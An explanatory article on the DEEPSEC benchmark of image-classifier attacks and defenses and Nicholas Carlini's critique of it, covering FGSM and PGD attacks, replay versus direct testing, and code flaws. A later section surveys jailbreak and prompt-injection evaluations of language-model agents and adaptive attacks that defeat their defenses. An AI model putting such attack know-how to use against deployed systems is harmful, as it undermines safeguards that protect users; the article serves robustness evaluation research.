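# DEEPSEC, a 2019 benchmark of adversarial attacks and defenses, and Nicholas Carlini's critique of it

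## What DEEPSEC tested and what it reported

DEEPSEC is a software platform for testing how well image classifiers withstand inputs altered to fool them. Shouling Ji's NESA group at Zhejiang University in China built it with outside co-authors. In *DEEPSEC* (2019), Ling, Ji and colleagues used it to run 16 published attacks against 13 published defenses. They presented the work in May 2019 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. That month Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Google, replied with *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019). He charged that the study never aimed its attacks at the defenses under test, that some of the code was wrong and that the summaries of the results were misleading.

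### Attacks on image classifiers

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each gray pixel or three for each colour pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which a changed version x′ of a natural image x is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. Here D is a measure of distance, and ε is a small number called the attacker's perturbation budget. Without a budget the task would be trivial, because the attacker could repaint a 3 as an 8, and a model that then answered 8 would be correct.

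Researchers mostly use three distances to measure how much an image has been changed. L0 is the number of pixels that differ, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The same change can be small under one distance and large under another. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image is a grid of 28 by 28 gray pixels. Flipping five pixels from black to white gives an L0 distance of 5, an L2 distance of about 2.2 and an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L∞ distance of 0.1. A defense can therefore work against changes that are small under one distance and fail against changes that are small under another, so a claim of robustness means little without the distance used and the maximum change allowed.

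They also have to say what the attacker knows. The two statements together make up the threat model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals but may be able to submit images and see the answers. A transfer attack can require even less access, because the attacker makes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another, which often works. An attack with any level of access can be adaptive, meaning that its author studied the defense and designed the attack to beat it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, such as "truck" for a photo of a cat.

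Many of the attacks in DEEPSEC rely on the model's gradient. In training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM:

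x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the parameters, y for the correct class and L for the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether that entry is positive or negative. Every value therefore moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. (An entry of exactly zero stays put.)

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect of such small nudges using a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, the nudges together shift the output by εmn. This shift can be large even when the budget ε is tiny, as long as n is large, and for images n runs to hundreds or thousands. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made one network misclassify 89.4% of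 the altered digits.

One step in a straight line is a crude way to search, though. Projected Gradient Descent, or PGD, repeats the step many times at a smaller size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The attacker recomputes the gradient at each new point xᵗ. If a step carries a pixel outside the budget around the original image, the projection Π moves it back to the edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the search from a random point inside the budget. They restarted it from many such points, up to 100,000 for a single image, and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that they had not proved it.

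### Training on the attack

The most direct defense is adversarial training, in which the developer makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted clean and FGSM images equally and regenerated the FGSM images as the model changed. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples made on the ordinary network also transferred to the adversarially trained one, fooling it 19.6% of the time. In the other direction, the rate was 40.9%.

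Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples instead. They describe the aim as two nested searches, an inner one for the perturbation that raises the loss most and an outer one for parameters that keep even that loss low. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, or about 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale. The trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under white-box FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of white-box PGD. They also found that networks trained only on FGSM examples with a large budget learned that attack and showed no robustness to PGD.

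The 13 defenses in DEEPSEC include adversarial training with a weak one-step attack (NAT) and adversarial training with PGD (PAT).

### The gap the platform was meant to fill

By the late 2010s, researchers had proposed many adversarial attacks and defenses, usually testing each one on their own models with their own settings. The results could contradict each other, as Ling and colleagues illustrate with defensive distillation.

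Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reasoned in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that steep gradients help an attacker, because a small change to the input then produces a big change in the output. They tried to flatten the gradients by training two networks. The developer trains the first network with its raw class scores divided by a number T, the temperature, before they become probabilities. The developer then uses those probabilities as labels to train the second network at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 when the second network is put to use. They tested the defense on MNIST against an existing attack that switches pixels fully on or off, two at a time, and at T = 100 it cut the attack's success rate to 0.45%.

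In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner examined why the attack had failed. A network that trains with its scores divided by 100 learns to produce scores roughly 100 times as large. In their replication, the average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. The pixel-switching attack used the raw scores and gave equal weight to every change in them, even for classes whose probability was practically zero. The inflated scores therefore led it to pick the wrong pixels. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again, took the gradient of the final probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing a pixel. The modified attack reached its chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on a network without the defense, so distillation gave no added protection against it. Two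 of the defense's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel, accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade the original version.

So the literature contained success rates of both 0.45% and 96.4% for attacks on the same defense. Ling and colleagues responded to this sort of conflict by testing attacks and defenses on the same models and images, with the same measurements. Carlini and Wagner had instead concluded that anyone who proposes a defense should work out why existing attacks fail and whether someone could adapt them. Running a fixed list of attacks under the same conditions makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't test whether those attacks could be adapted to a particular defense.

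### Five modules

The DeepSec software has five modules, according to the NESA group's project page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*. Two contain the attack and defense methods, and the other three evaluate them.

The attack module has 16 attacks, eight untargeted and eight targeted. They range from FGSM and its one-step relatives, through iterative methods such as PGD, to slower optimization attacks that look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The defense module has 13 defenses. Ten of them try to classify altered images correctly. These include several forms of adversarial training, methods like distillation that smooth or hide the gradient, methods that transform the image before the model processes it, and one that classifies many points around the input and takes a vote. The other three are detectors, which only flag an input as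 suspicious, so the study had to score them separately.

DEEPSEC's attack utility module computes ten metrics. Some measure how often the attack fools the model and how confident the model is in its wrong answer. Others measure how visible the change is, using the three distances and measures closer to human perception. A third group measures whether an adversarial example still works after blurring or compression, and another metric records computing time. This is more than most attack papers of the period reported. The breadth is a merit of the design, because an attack that always fools the model but fails after ordinary image compression is of limited use to someone who has to upload a picture.

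The defense utility module has five metrics, which measure how a defense affects the model on clean images. One is the change in accuracy. Two more split that change into images the defended model newly gets right and images it newly gets wrong. The last two measure shifts in the model's confidence and in its full set of output probabilities. The fifth module, security evaluation, tests defenses against attacks, and nearly the whole dispute is about this module.

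### From raw model to score

According to the instructions in their code repository, Ling and colleagues first trained an undefended model for each dataset. The MNIST model reached 99.27% accuracy on clean test images. The CIFAR-10 model, a fairly small 20-layer network called ResNet-20, reached 85.95%. For each model, they then randomly selected 1,000 images that it classified correctly. This restriction makes sense because a model already fails on the other images without an attack.

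DEEPSEC ran every attack on the undefended model and saved the altered images. It also built a defended model for each defense. For the final comparison, it kept only the images that had fooled the undefended model, fed them to each defended model, and counted how many that model classified correctly.

DEEPSEC made the images without using the defended models, which was Carlini's first objection. It also kept only images that fooled the undefended model, so that model would score exactly 0% on the set. Any other network, even one with no defense, would probably score higher simply because it would not make all the same mistakes, so 0% is a poor baseline for judging whether a defense has helped.

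### What the study reported

On CIFAR-10, the defenses that name a class got 58.4% of these images right on average, across attacks and defenses. NAT scored highest, at 82.2%. Ling and colleagues described all the defenses as "more or less" effective. Their more cautious finding, which has held up better, was that no defense was universal. Defenses that stopped some attacks well let others through, including defenses whose inventors had presented them as general.

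NAT's first place is surprising because it trains with a weak one-step attack, yet it ranked ahead of PAT, which trains with PGD. Mądry and colleagues had found that FGSM training gave no protection against PGD at large budgets. NAT's 82.2% is also far above the 45.8% that their own network scored under white-box attack. The two percentages come from different tests, networks and budgets, so NAT's score does not show that it is the stronger defense. Something in DEEPSEC's test must account for at least part of the gap.

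Ling and colleagues added two case studies. The first tested whether an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models, does better than a single defense. An ensemble of the three best defenses reached 84% on CIFAR-10, not far above NAT alone. They took this to mean that an ensemble does little for overall performance but improves the worst results, because one member can cover for another that does badly against a particular attack. That is plausible for images made in advance, but the case study did not test an attacker who knew about the ensemble and targeted all three members at once.

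The second case study tested whether adversarial examples made for the original CIFAR-10 model transferred to three other models without defenses. On average, 42.4% did. DEEPSEC treated this as a result about attacks, and as confirmation that transfer is a real risk for a model whose details are secret.

The 42.4% transfer rate can also serve as the baseline that the main experiment lacks. Taken at face value, it means that another undefended model classifies 57.6% of the examples correctly, close to the 58.4% average for the defended models. The comparison is rough, because the two averages may weight the attacks differently, and a targeted example can fail to transfer to its intended class and still cause an error. But on these numbers, the average defense did about as well as switching to a different undefended network. NAT's 82.2% is well above that level, so NAT did offer some protection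 against replayed images.

### The critique

Carlini posted his critique to the preprint server arXiv on 17 May 2019. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2019), which had accepted the DEEPSEC paper, ran from 20 to 22 May in San Francisco, and its poster list includes the critique under the same title. On 23 May he gave a keynote at the neighbouring Deep Learning and Security Workshop (2019) on how to make and measure progress in the field.

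Carlini calls DEEPSEC's goals laudable but its results "fundamentally flawed and misleading". He argues that it tested the defenses with attacks made against undefended models, and that faulty implementations made attacks and defenses look much weaker than they are. He also says that it judged each defense by an average over attacks rather than by the most effective attack, got several statistical analyses wrong, and reported no variance. As a result, he argues, it drew invalid and sweeping conclusions.

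## Choosing which attacks a defense must face

Carlini's main objection is that DEEPSEC reused adversarial examples from an undefended model instead of attacking each defense. Carlini argues that only attacks crafted against a defense can measure its strength, and compares DEEPSEC's test to testing one cipher with an attack made for another. One attack on the cipher DES uses a linear characteristic, a statistical link between bits of the message, the key and the encrypted text that results from DES's design. Someone who tried that pattern on RC2, a different cipher, would learn nothing about RC2's strength, and would have to look for patterns in RC2 itself.

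An unfinished draft of the critique on Carlini's website illustrates the point with the example of a processor that stores the bytes of a number in an unusual order. All existing malware fails on it, but only because nobody has rewritten the malware yet.

The cipher comparison is a little unfair to DEEPSEC, because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, whereas there is no reason to expect a pattern in DES to appear in RC2. A replay test can therefore identify a bad defense. If replayed images fool a model, an attacker who knows the defense can use the same images and do at least as well. The replay score is an upper limit on the model's accuracy on those images against a better-informed attacker with the same budget, but the true accuracy could be anywhere below that limit. Carlini accepts in the draft that such a test is "not useless", because it measures transfer.

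### The dispute over "white-box"

Ling and colleagues describe their tests as "non-adaptive and white-box", while Carlini calls them non-adaptive, black-box, zero-query and transfer-only. The labels differ because the tests involve two models. DEEPSEC's attacker makes the images using full access to the original model, so the attack is white-box on that model. But the score is for the defended model, which the attacker knows nothing about and cannot submit images to beforehand, making the attack black-box there. Readers of a table of defense scores would take "white-box" to refer to the defended model, and in that sense the label is wrong.

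The test is mild even for a black-box one, because DEEPSEC's attacker could not query the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training algorithm.

The best reply to Carlini is in the DEEPSEC paper, which lists its use of non-adaptive attacks as a limitation and adds that adaptive attacks would be easy to include. A careful reader therefore knows that nobody redesigned an attack to suit a defense. But a non-adaptive attack can still be white-box. For example, an evaluator can run standard PGD, unchanged, on the defended model using that model's gradients. Carlini says that a white-box evaluation has to include at least this. DEEPSEC left out both this kind of attack and adaptive attacks, and readers can learn only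 of the second omission from the word "non-adaptive".

Replaying saves work, because 16 attacks need only 16 sets of images per dataset, while running each attack directly on the ten defenses that output a class would take 160. It also means that every defense starts from the same pool of images. These are good reasons to include a replay test, but its result doesn't measure white-box robustness.

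Carlini also says in his draft that DEEPSEC's code had no way to run the attacks on a new defended model, which would suggest that "easy to include" is optimistic. But his explanation breaks off after three words and the final critique omits the claim, so the draft is weak evidence for it.

### One network, two tests

Mądry and colleagues had already run both kinds of test on CIFAR-10, using seven steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of about 0.03 in each. For the replay test, they generated the adversarial images on a separately trained, undefended network of the same design. The table gives the share of images that their larger networks classified correctly.

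| How the network was trained | Clean images | PGD images replayed from an undefended network | PGD run directly on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| One-step adversarial training (FGSM) | 90.3% | 56.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 86.0% | 50.0% |

A network given one-step training got every image wrong when PGD ran directly on it, although the training appears to be a decent defense in the replay test, where it raised accuracy from zero to 56.5%. A smaller network with the same training also fell to 0.0% under direct PGD. The larger network still classified 95.1% of images correctly under FGSM, the attack it had trained on, which is more than it did on clean images. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a narrow range of examples that a network can learn to recognize them.

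Replayed images lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. When the drop is that small, a replay test mostly measures accuracy on clean images, so a weak defense that does little harm to clean accuracy could rank above a stronger one.

This could have helped DEEPSEC's one-step defense, NAT, finish ahead of its PGD defense, PAT, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, PGD training came out well ahead even on replayed images, by 86.0% to 56.5%. Carlini also found faults in DEEPSEC's PAT code, which may explain some of the reversal.

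### Direct attacks on defenses that DEEPSEC included

More than a year before DEEPSEC appeared, Athalye and colleagues had attacked several of the defenses it tested. They studied nine methods accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, leaving out any that came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. Such a defense makes the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless, so an attack that follows the gradient fails to find adversarial examples even though they still exist nearby. Using attacks adapted to obfuscated gradients, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

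Five of the nine methods have counterparts among the DEEPSEC defenses that output a class label: thermometer encoding, PixelDefend, randomization, input transformations and PGD training. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image back toward typical ones before classification. Randomization resizes and pads the image at random. The input transformations include compressing the image and rebuilding it from clean patches.

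| Defense | Images | Budget | Accuracy in the inventors' tests | Accuracy under direct attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Randomization | ImageNet | L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | small L2 budget | over 60% | 0% |
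| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |

Under direct attack, none of the five reaches DEEPSEC's CIFAR-10 average of 58.4%, and only PGD training comes close. The two ImageNet rows are not directly comparable with that average, because ImageNet has larger photographs in many more classes and is harder to defend.

One of DEEPSEC's attacks takes repeated steps toward the class that the model considers least likely. It fooled the undefended model on all 1,000 images, but Carlini cites a success rate of only 16.3% when DEEPSEC replayed those images against PAT, its PGD-trained model. PAT therefore classified 83.7% correctly, compared with 47% for PGD training in the direct test. The networks and attacks differ, so replay can't explain all of this gap of almost 37 points. But Mądry and colleagues found a gap of 36 points between replayed and direct attacks when they kept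 the attack and budget the same.

A direct attack can also give misleading results if it doesn't suit the defense. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reports 80% accuracy for its adversarially trained version under direct attack, but only 67% on images replayed from another adversarially trained network. Athalye and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, since an attacker who knows more should never do worse. It is also suspicious when a one-step attack beats an iterative one, or when an attack allowed unlimited distortion fails on some images. Replay tests like DEEPSEC's therefore belong in an evaluation as a check on the direct attacks.

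The adapted attack then reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than PGD training achieves without the encoding. The combined defense had been trained against a weaker attack and did not withstand this one.

DEEPSEC's replay test also missed a weakness that replayed images can expose. Among its three detectors, it ranked one called LID first for average detection rate. LID measures how far an input lies from its neighbours. Athalye and colleagues found that it failed to detect adversarial examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker made them on the original classifier without knowing about the detector. That is exactly DEEPSEC's setting, so the choice of images matters in a replay test as well. (LID's inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense.)

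### How far the attacker may go

Mądry and colleagues designed PGD training on CIFAR-10 to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.031. DEEPSEC used budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times as large. Carlini objects that a budget should guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. He writes in his draft, without giving measurements, that people often struggle to classify CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.1, but he left the remark out of the final version.

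Some of DEEPSEC's tests used budgets as large as 0.5 and 0.6, and the objection to these follows from arithmetic alone. On the 0-to-1 scale, no pixel is more than 0.5 away from middle grey, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same solid grey rectangle. The classifier then has to give the same answer every time, and with ten equally common classes it will be right about 10% of the time. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can set every pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever its starting value, which is enough to draw a faint version of a different picture.

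Any accuracy well above 10% at these budgets means the attack was too weak to find the grey image. Mądry and colleagues had made this criticism of an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

The large budgets make the test harder than anything PAT's inventors claimed it could withstand, but replaying images makes it easier than a direct attack. Nobody knows how far these two effects cancel out, so PAT's score neither confirms nor refutes the original claim.

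DEEPSEC also tested defenses against attacks based on distances the defenses were not built for. PAT trains only on L∞ examples, and Athalye and colleagues note that such training gives limited protection under other distances. A poor result against an L0 attack is useful to know but doesn't contradict the claims of PAT's inventors. Carlini raises the same problem with the way DEEPSEC scored attacks. Each attack is designed to keep one distance small, but DEEPSEC scored every attack on every distance. An L∞ attack that slightly changes almost every pixel will therefore have a terrible L0 score.

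There is a good case for testing a defense outside its stated threat model, because real attackers need not stay within it. A common benchmark can hardly avoid such tests when its defenses make different claims. Carlini accepts them as long as the evaluator discloses them, as do Athalye and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues tested their own networks with L2 attacks and with budgets larger than the one used in training, which they marked on their graphs. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget exceeded the training value.

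*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) makes the mismatch clear in its title. (L1 distance is the sum of the changes to all pixels.) It also notes that the MNIST model was trained with a budget of 0.3 and should be expected to do badly beyond that budget. Retraining with larger budgets did not work. DEEPSEC could have addressed most of this objection by listing, next to each score, the budget and distance that the defense's inventors had claimed.

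### Adaptive testing since DEEPSEC

By 2020, most inventors of defenses had accepted that they needed to design attacks against their own work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defenses were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by the time of writing. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 recent defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which the inventors had tested with adaptive attacks. Their attacks broke all 13, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. When contacted, every team of inventors acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that did not respond.

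The defenses' inventors had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without asking whether it suited theirs. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defenses. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This counts heavily against Ling and colleagues' reply that adaptive attacks are easy to add, because someone has to study each defense to work out what the attack should be, though adding it to a software platform may well be easy.

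Evaluators partly solved this problem by restricting the defenses. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes public leaderboards that used predefined attacks and excluded defenses that were hard to evaluate, such as those with random components or steps that have no usable gradient. This rule makes a fixed list of attacks much more trustworthy, but it would have excluded several of DEEPSEC's defenses, including randomization.

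Fixed, or non-adaptive, attacks are common again in research on language models. Defenses for these models try to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that many academic evaluations still use non-adaptive attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most security evaluations of AI agents do too, and finds that defenses usually do worse once attackers can query the system and revise their attacks.

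In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defenses that did best against fixed injections rarely let one through, but adaptive attacks on the same defenses succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one earlier study that bypassed 12 language-model defenses and another that bypassed all eight it tested, but describes adaptive testing of web-browsing agents as limited in scope. Its experiments separate conditions that DEEPSEC grouped under the label "white-box". One attacker doesn't know the defense, while another knows how it works and can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, but cannot see the model's weights. In a separate transfer test, the attacker sends no queries and reuses pages made for a different agent, much as DEEPSEC's attacker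 reused images.

Designing a new attack for every defense takes skilled people a lot of time, and so far software has only partly replaced them. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that existing automated attacks are slow and expensive, and that human experts routinely outperform them. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether an AI agent can read an image defense's paper and code, then produce adversarial examples that beat it. The benchmark has 75 defenses, and the agent succeeded 13% of the time on the ones taken from real research. AI agents have become much better at programming since that result was published in March 2025, so it is a poor guide to what they can do now.

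## Checking the re-implemented code, and how the authors responded

Ling and colleagues rewrote 16 attacks and 13 defenses to fit a single interface, and a bug in any of them could distort the benchmark's comparisons. An attack with a bug still produces altered images, but they fool the model less often than they should, and the output doesn't show whether the model was hard to fool or the code was wrong. A weak attack can make every defense look better, and a badly implemented defense can look worse than the version its inventors published.

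The usual way to check re-implemented code is to reproduce a known result before measuring anything new. Carlini considers independent rewrites extremely valuable for confirming published results, if researchers then compare them with existing code. He writes that CleverHans, a software library whose technical report he co-wrote, already had correct, open-source versions of everything he examined, and that DEEPSEC did not compare its code with them.

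### Four attacks on MNIST

Carlini examined four of the attacks. The table shows how often each fooled an undefended MNIST model. FGSM, BIM and PGD were limited to an L∞ distortion of 0.3, while JSMA could change 10% of the pixels.

| Attack | Success in DEEPSEC | Success elsewhere | Where the second figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's version, run on DEEPSEC's model |
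| JSMA | 76% | 95% | CleverHans version, run on DEEPSEC's model |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

JSMA, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, is the pixel-switching attack that Papernot and colleagues used to test defensive distillation. BIM, the Basic Iterative Method, takes repeated small steps like PGD but starts from the original image instead of a random point near it.

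The FGSM result is the most worrying. The attack is a one-line formula with a single setting, ε, so two correct implementations should produce nearly the same images from the same model.

Carlini's unfinished draft, which has different figures from the final critique, describes how he cross-checked this attack. DEEPSEC's code uses the machine-learning framework PyTorch, but CleverHans worked only with TensorFlow, so he copied the weights of DEEPSEC's trained model into a TensorFlow model. He confirmed that the two models gave the same predictions, with the same confidence, on every training and test image. He then made FGSM images with CleverHans and tested the original PyTorch model on them, and it misclassified them at the same rate. This rules out a copying error. Ling and colleagues deserve some credit for releasing their code and trained models, without which nobody could have run this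 check.

Random variation doesn't explain the gap either. Repeated runs of DEEPSEC's FGSM gave different results, which is odd for an attack with no random step, but 66% is almost five standard deviations above their average.

On DEEPSEC's network, Carlini's version of FGSM reached 66%, compared with DEEPSEC's 30.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues reached 89.4% with a smaller budget, but they attacked a different network, so comparing DEEPSEC with their published figure alone would have exaggerated the gap. Carlini's BIM and PGD comparisons have this weakness, since the 100% figures come from other networks. Even so, it would be remarkable for a network with no defense to withstand PGD on 17.6% of images at a budget of 0.3. The attack may have had a bug or taken too few steps, but we can't tell which from the success rate alone.

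For JSMA, Carlini ran DEEPSEC's code himself and got 72.3%, close to the published 76%, so the low figure was not a misprint. He couldn't compare this with the success rate that JSMA's inventors had published, because they had allowed changes to 14.5% of the pixels. His own earlier rewrite had reached 90% by changing 78 pixels, 10% of an MNIST image. He also tested DEEPSEC's version against the CleverHans version it was based on, giving each a solid black image and targeting each of the ten digits in turn. The resulting images differed substantially, and since the model and input were the same, the difference has to come from the code or its settings.

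These faults also affect the defense scores, because DEEPSEC tested defenses only on images that had fooled the undefended model. From a pool of 1,000 images, an attack with a 30.4% success rate yields 304 test images, compared with 660 at a 66% success rate. The missing images might have been easier or harder for the defended models to classify, so the defense scores could be too high or too low.

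Carlini reports at least one significant flaw in each of the four attacks and in the one defense he studied. He did not check the other 12 attacks and 12 defenses. If he picked these five methods because their results looked suspicious, the rest may be less likely to have such flaws.

### PGD training and the authors' reply

Carlini examined PAT, DEEPSEC's version of PGD adversarial training. In February 2019, almost three months before the conference, he listed three faults in *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), a thread on DEEPSEC's GitHub code page. DEEPSEC trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images instead of only adversarial ones, used too small a network, and trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training images) instead of 83. Ling and colleagues replied within three weeks.

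They accepted the first point, writing that they had "carelessly mixed" the two kinds of image, and promised to fix the code soon. The appendix of their paper says that PAT trains only on adversarial examples, which also suggests that the mixing was a slip. But they argued that it should not have weakened the defense, because a clean image is itself within the attacker's budget. The argument is easier to judge with the training loss written out:

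w · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − w) · max L(θ, x′, y)

The maximum is over all images x′ within the budget around x, and w is the weight on clean images. Mądry and colleagues set w to zero. The clean loss can't exceed the maximum, so if training brought the maximum close to zero, the clean term would make no difference. On CIFAR-10, training doesn't bring the maximum close to zero. Even Mądry and colleagues' large PGD-trained network misclassified about half of the images under direct attack. When a network can't make both terms small, the clean term makes training favor accuracy on clean images over robustness. Aleksander Mądry joined the thread and wrote that his group had found that mixing produced less robust models overall.

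This fault probably doesn't explain why PAT finished behind NAT. A PGD-trained network's score in a replay test depends mostly on its clean accuracy, so adding clean images to the training may even have raised PAT's score.

The size of the network is a better candidate. Mądry and colleagues had trained a standard network and one with layers ten times as wide on CIFAR-10. With PGD training, the smaller network classified 79.4% of clean images correctly and the wider one 87.3%. With one-step training, the smaller network classified 87.4% correctly and the wider one 90.3%. Clean accuracy was therefore about eight points lower on the smaller network with PGD training, but only about three points lower with one-step training. On MNIST, their smallest networks gave the same answer to every image after PGD training. Using one small network for every defense would tend to favour NAT in a replay test.

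The training time matters less for the CIFAR-10 ranking because Carlini's figure of 83 epochs refers to MNIST. His published critique doesn't name the dataset, but his GitHub post makes it clear. Carlini says only that the three differences "possibly" caused the reversal. Testing this would require retraining PAT without the faults and rerunning DEEPSEC's comparison.

Ling and colleagues said they had chosen the network size and training time deliberately. They had given every defense the same architecture, number of epochs, batch size and optimizer as the original model, because they thought it might be unfair to compare defenses built on different networks. Carlini answered that the need for a larger network was one of the main findings of the paper that introduced PGD training, so a version that ignores it should not be called PGD training. He added that people will dismiss reproduction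 research if they can say it tested something else.

Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. The shared setup suits someone who can only run a small network and wants to know which defense works best on it. It doesn't measure how well PGD training works when developers follow its inventors' instructions. Mądry accepted that a fixed architecture and a fixed number of training steps could make a fair comparison, as long as the evaluator retuned the other settings, such as those of the PGD attack used in training. But he objected to drawing broad conclusions from a setup that might severely weaken one of the defenses.

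In the same reply, Ling and colleagues said it would be better to add a second set of experiments in which all the defenses that retrain the model share a larger network. This sensible remedy would have kept the comparison equal while giving PGD training the capacity it needs.

### Other replies and the state of the code

In another thread, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), Ling and colleagues answered Carlini's doubts about whether their software could run attacks on a defended model. They wrote that users could do this for most defenses by replacing the original model's file with the defended model's, and Carlini did not dispute this. If they were right, their software could have run the direct test the study left out, at least with standard attacks.

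On adaptive attacks, they pointed to the paper's stated scope and argued that such attacks depend on the attacker's skill, so nobody can prove that a given one is the best possible. That is true, but any adaptive attack that succeeds is informative, because it shows that the defense fails at the budget the attack used.

Carlini set that disagreement aside and asked that the abstract, the introduction, the conclusion and every general claim say that the results covered only transfer attacks. For example, he proposed changing "defending against some adversarial attacks" to "defending against transfer-only attacks". He reported that a speaker at NDSS, another security conference, had already quoted the DEEPSEC paper as evidence that existing defenses work in the white-box setting. This is only his account of one talk, but the paper's use of "white-box" makes that misreading likely.

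Carlini's critique in May repeated all three objections to PAT without mentioning that the authors had admitted one and given reasons for the other two. No point-by-point reply to the published critique is known.

The public record of the code doesn't show whether the promised fix was ever made. In a repository note, Ling and colleagues say they rebuilt all the code to make it easier to read and adapt, but they list no corrections. The last recorded change was on 21 May 2019, during the conference and four days after Carlini posted his critique. An August 2024 copy of the repository's records shows 15 open issues, and the DeepSec project page offers "Version 0.0" for download. Anyone using PAT from this code should therefore check the training loss first. Correcting the loss would not change the published scores unless someone also retrained the model and repeated the tests.

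### Sanity checks for an attack

Evaluators can catch many of these problems without reading any code. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared in the same month as the GitHub threads, Carlini and colleagues recommend a series of checks. They wrote them mainly for people testing a new defense, but most also suit a benchmark:

1. Run the attack on a similar model without the defense and compare the result with earlier work. If the attack fails there, its failure on a defended model means nothing.
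2. Check that iterative attacks do better than one-step attacks.
3. Raise the budget and check that the success rate rises with it. At a very large budget, the model should do no better than guessing.
4. Give the attack more steps. If it keeps improving, it had not finished.
5. Compare it with attacks that don't use gradients, including random search, and with images transferred from another model. If these succeed where the gradient attack fails, the gradients are probably misleading.

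DEEPSEC reports success rates well below 100% for BIM and PGD on an undefended MNIST model, which is inconsistent with earlier work. The authors should have looked for a bug or run the attacks for more steps before using the resulting images to rank defenses.

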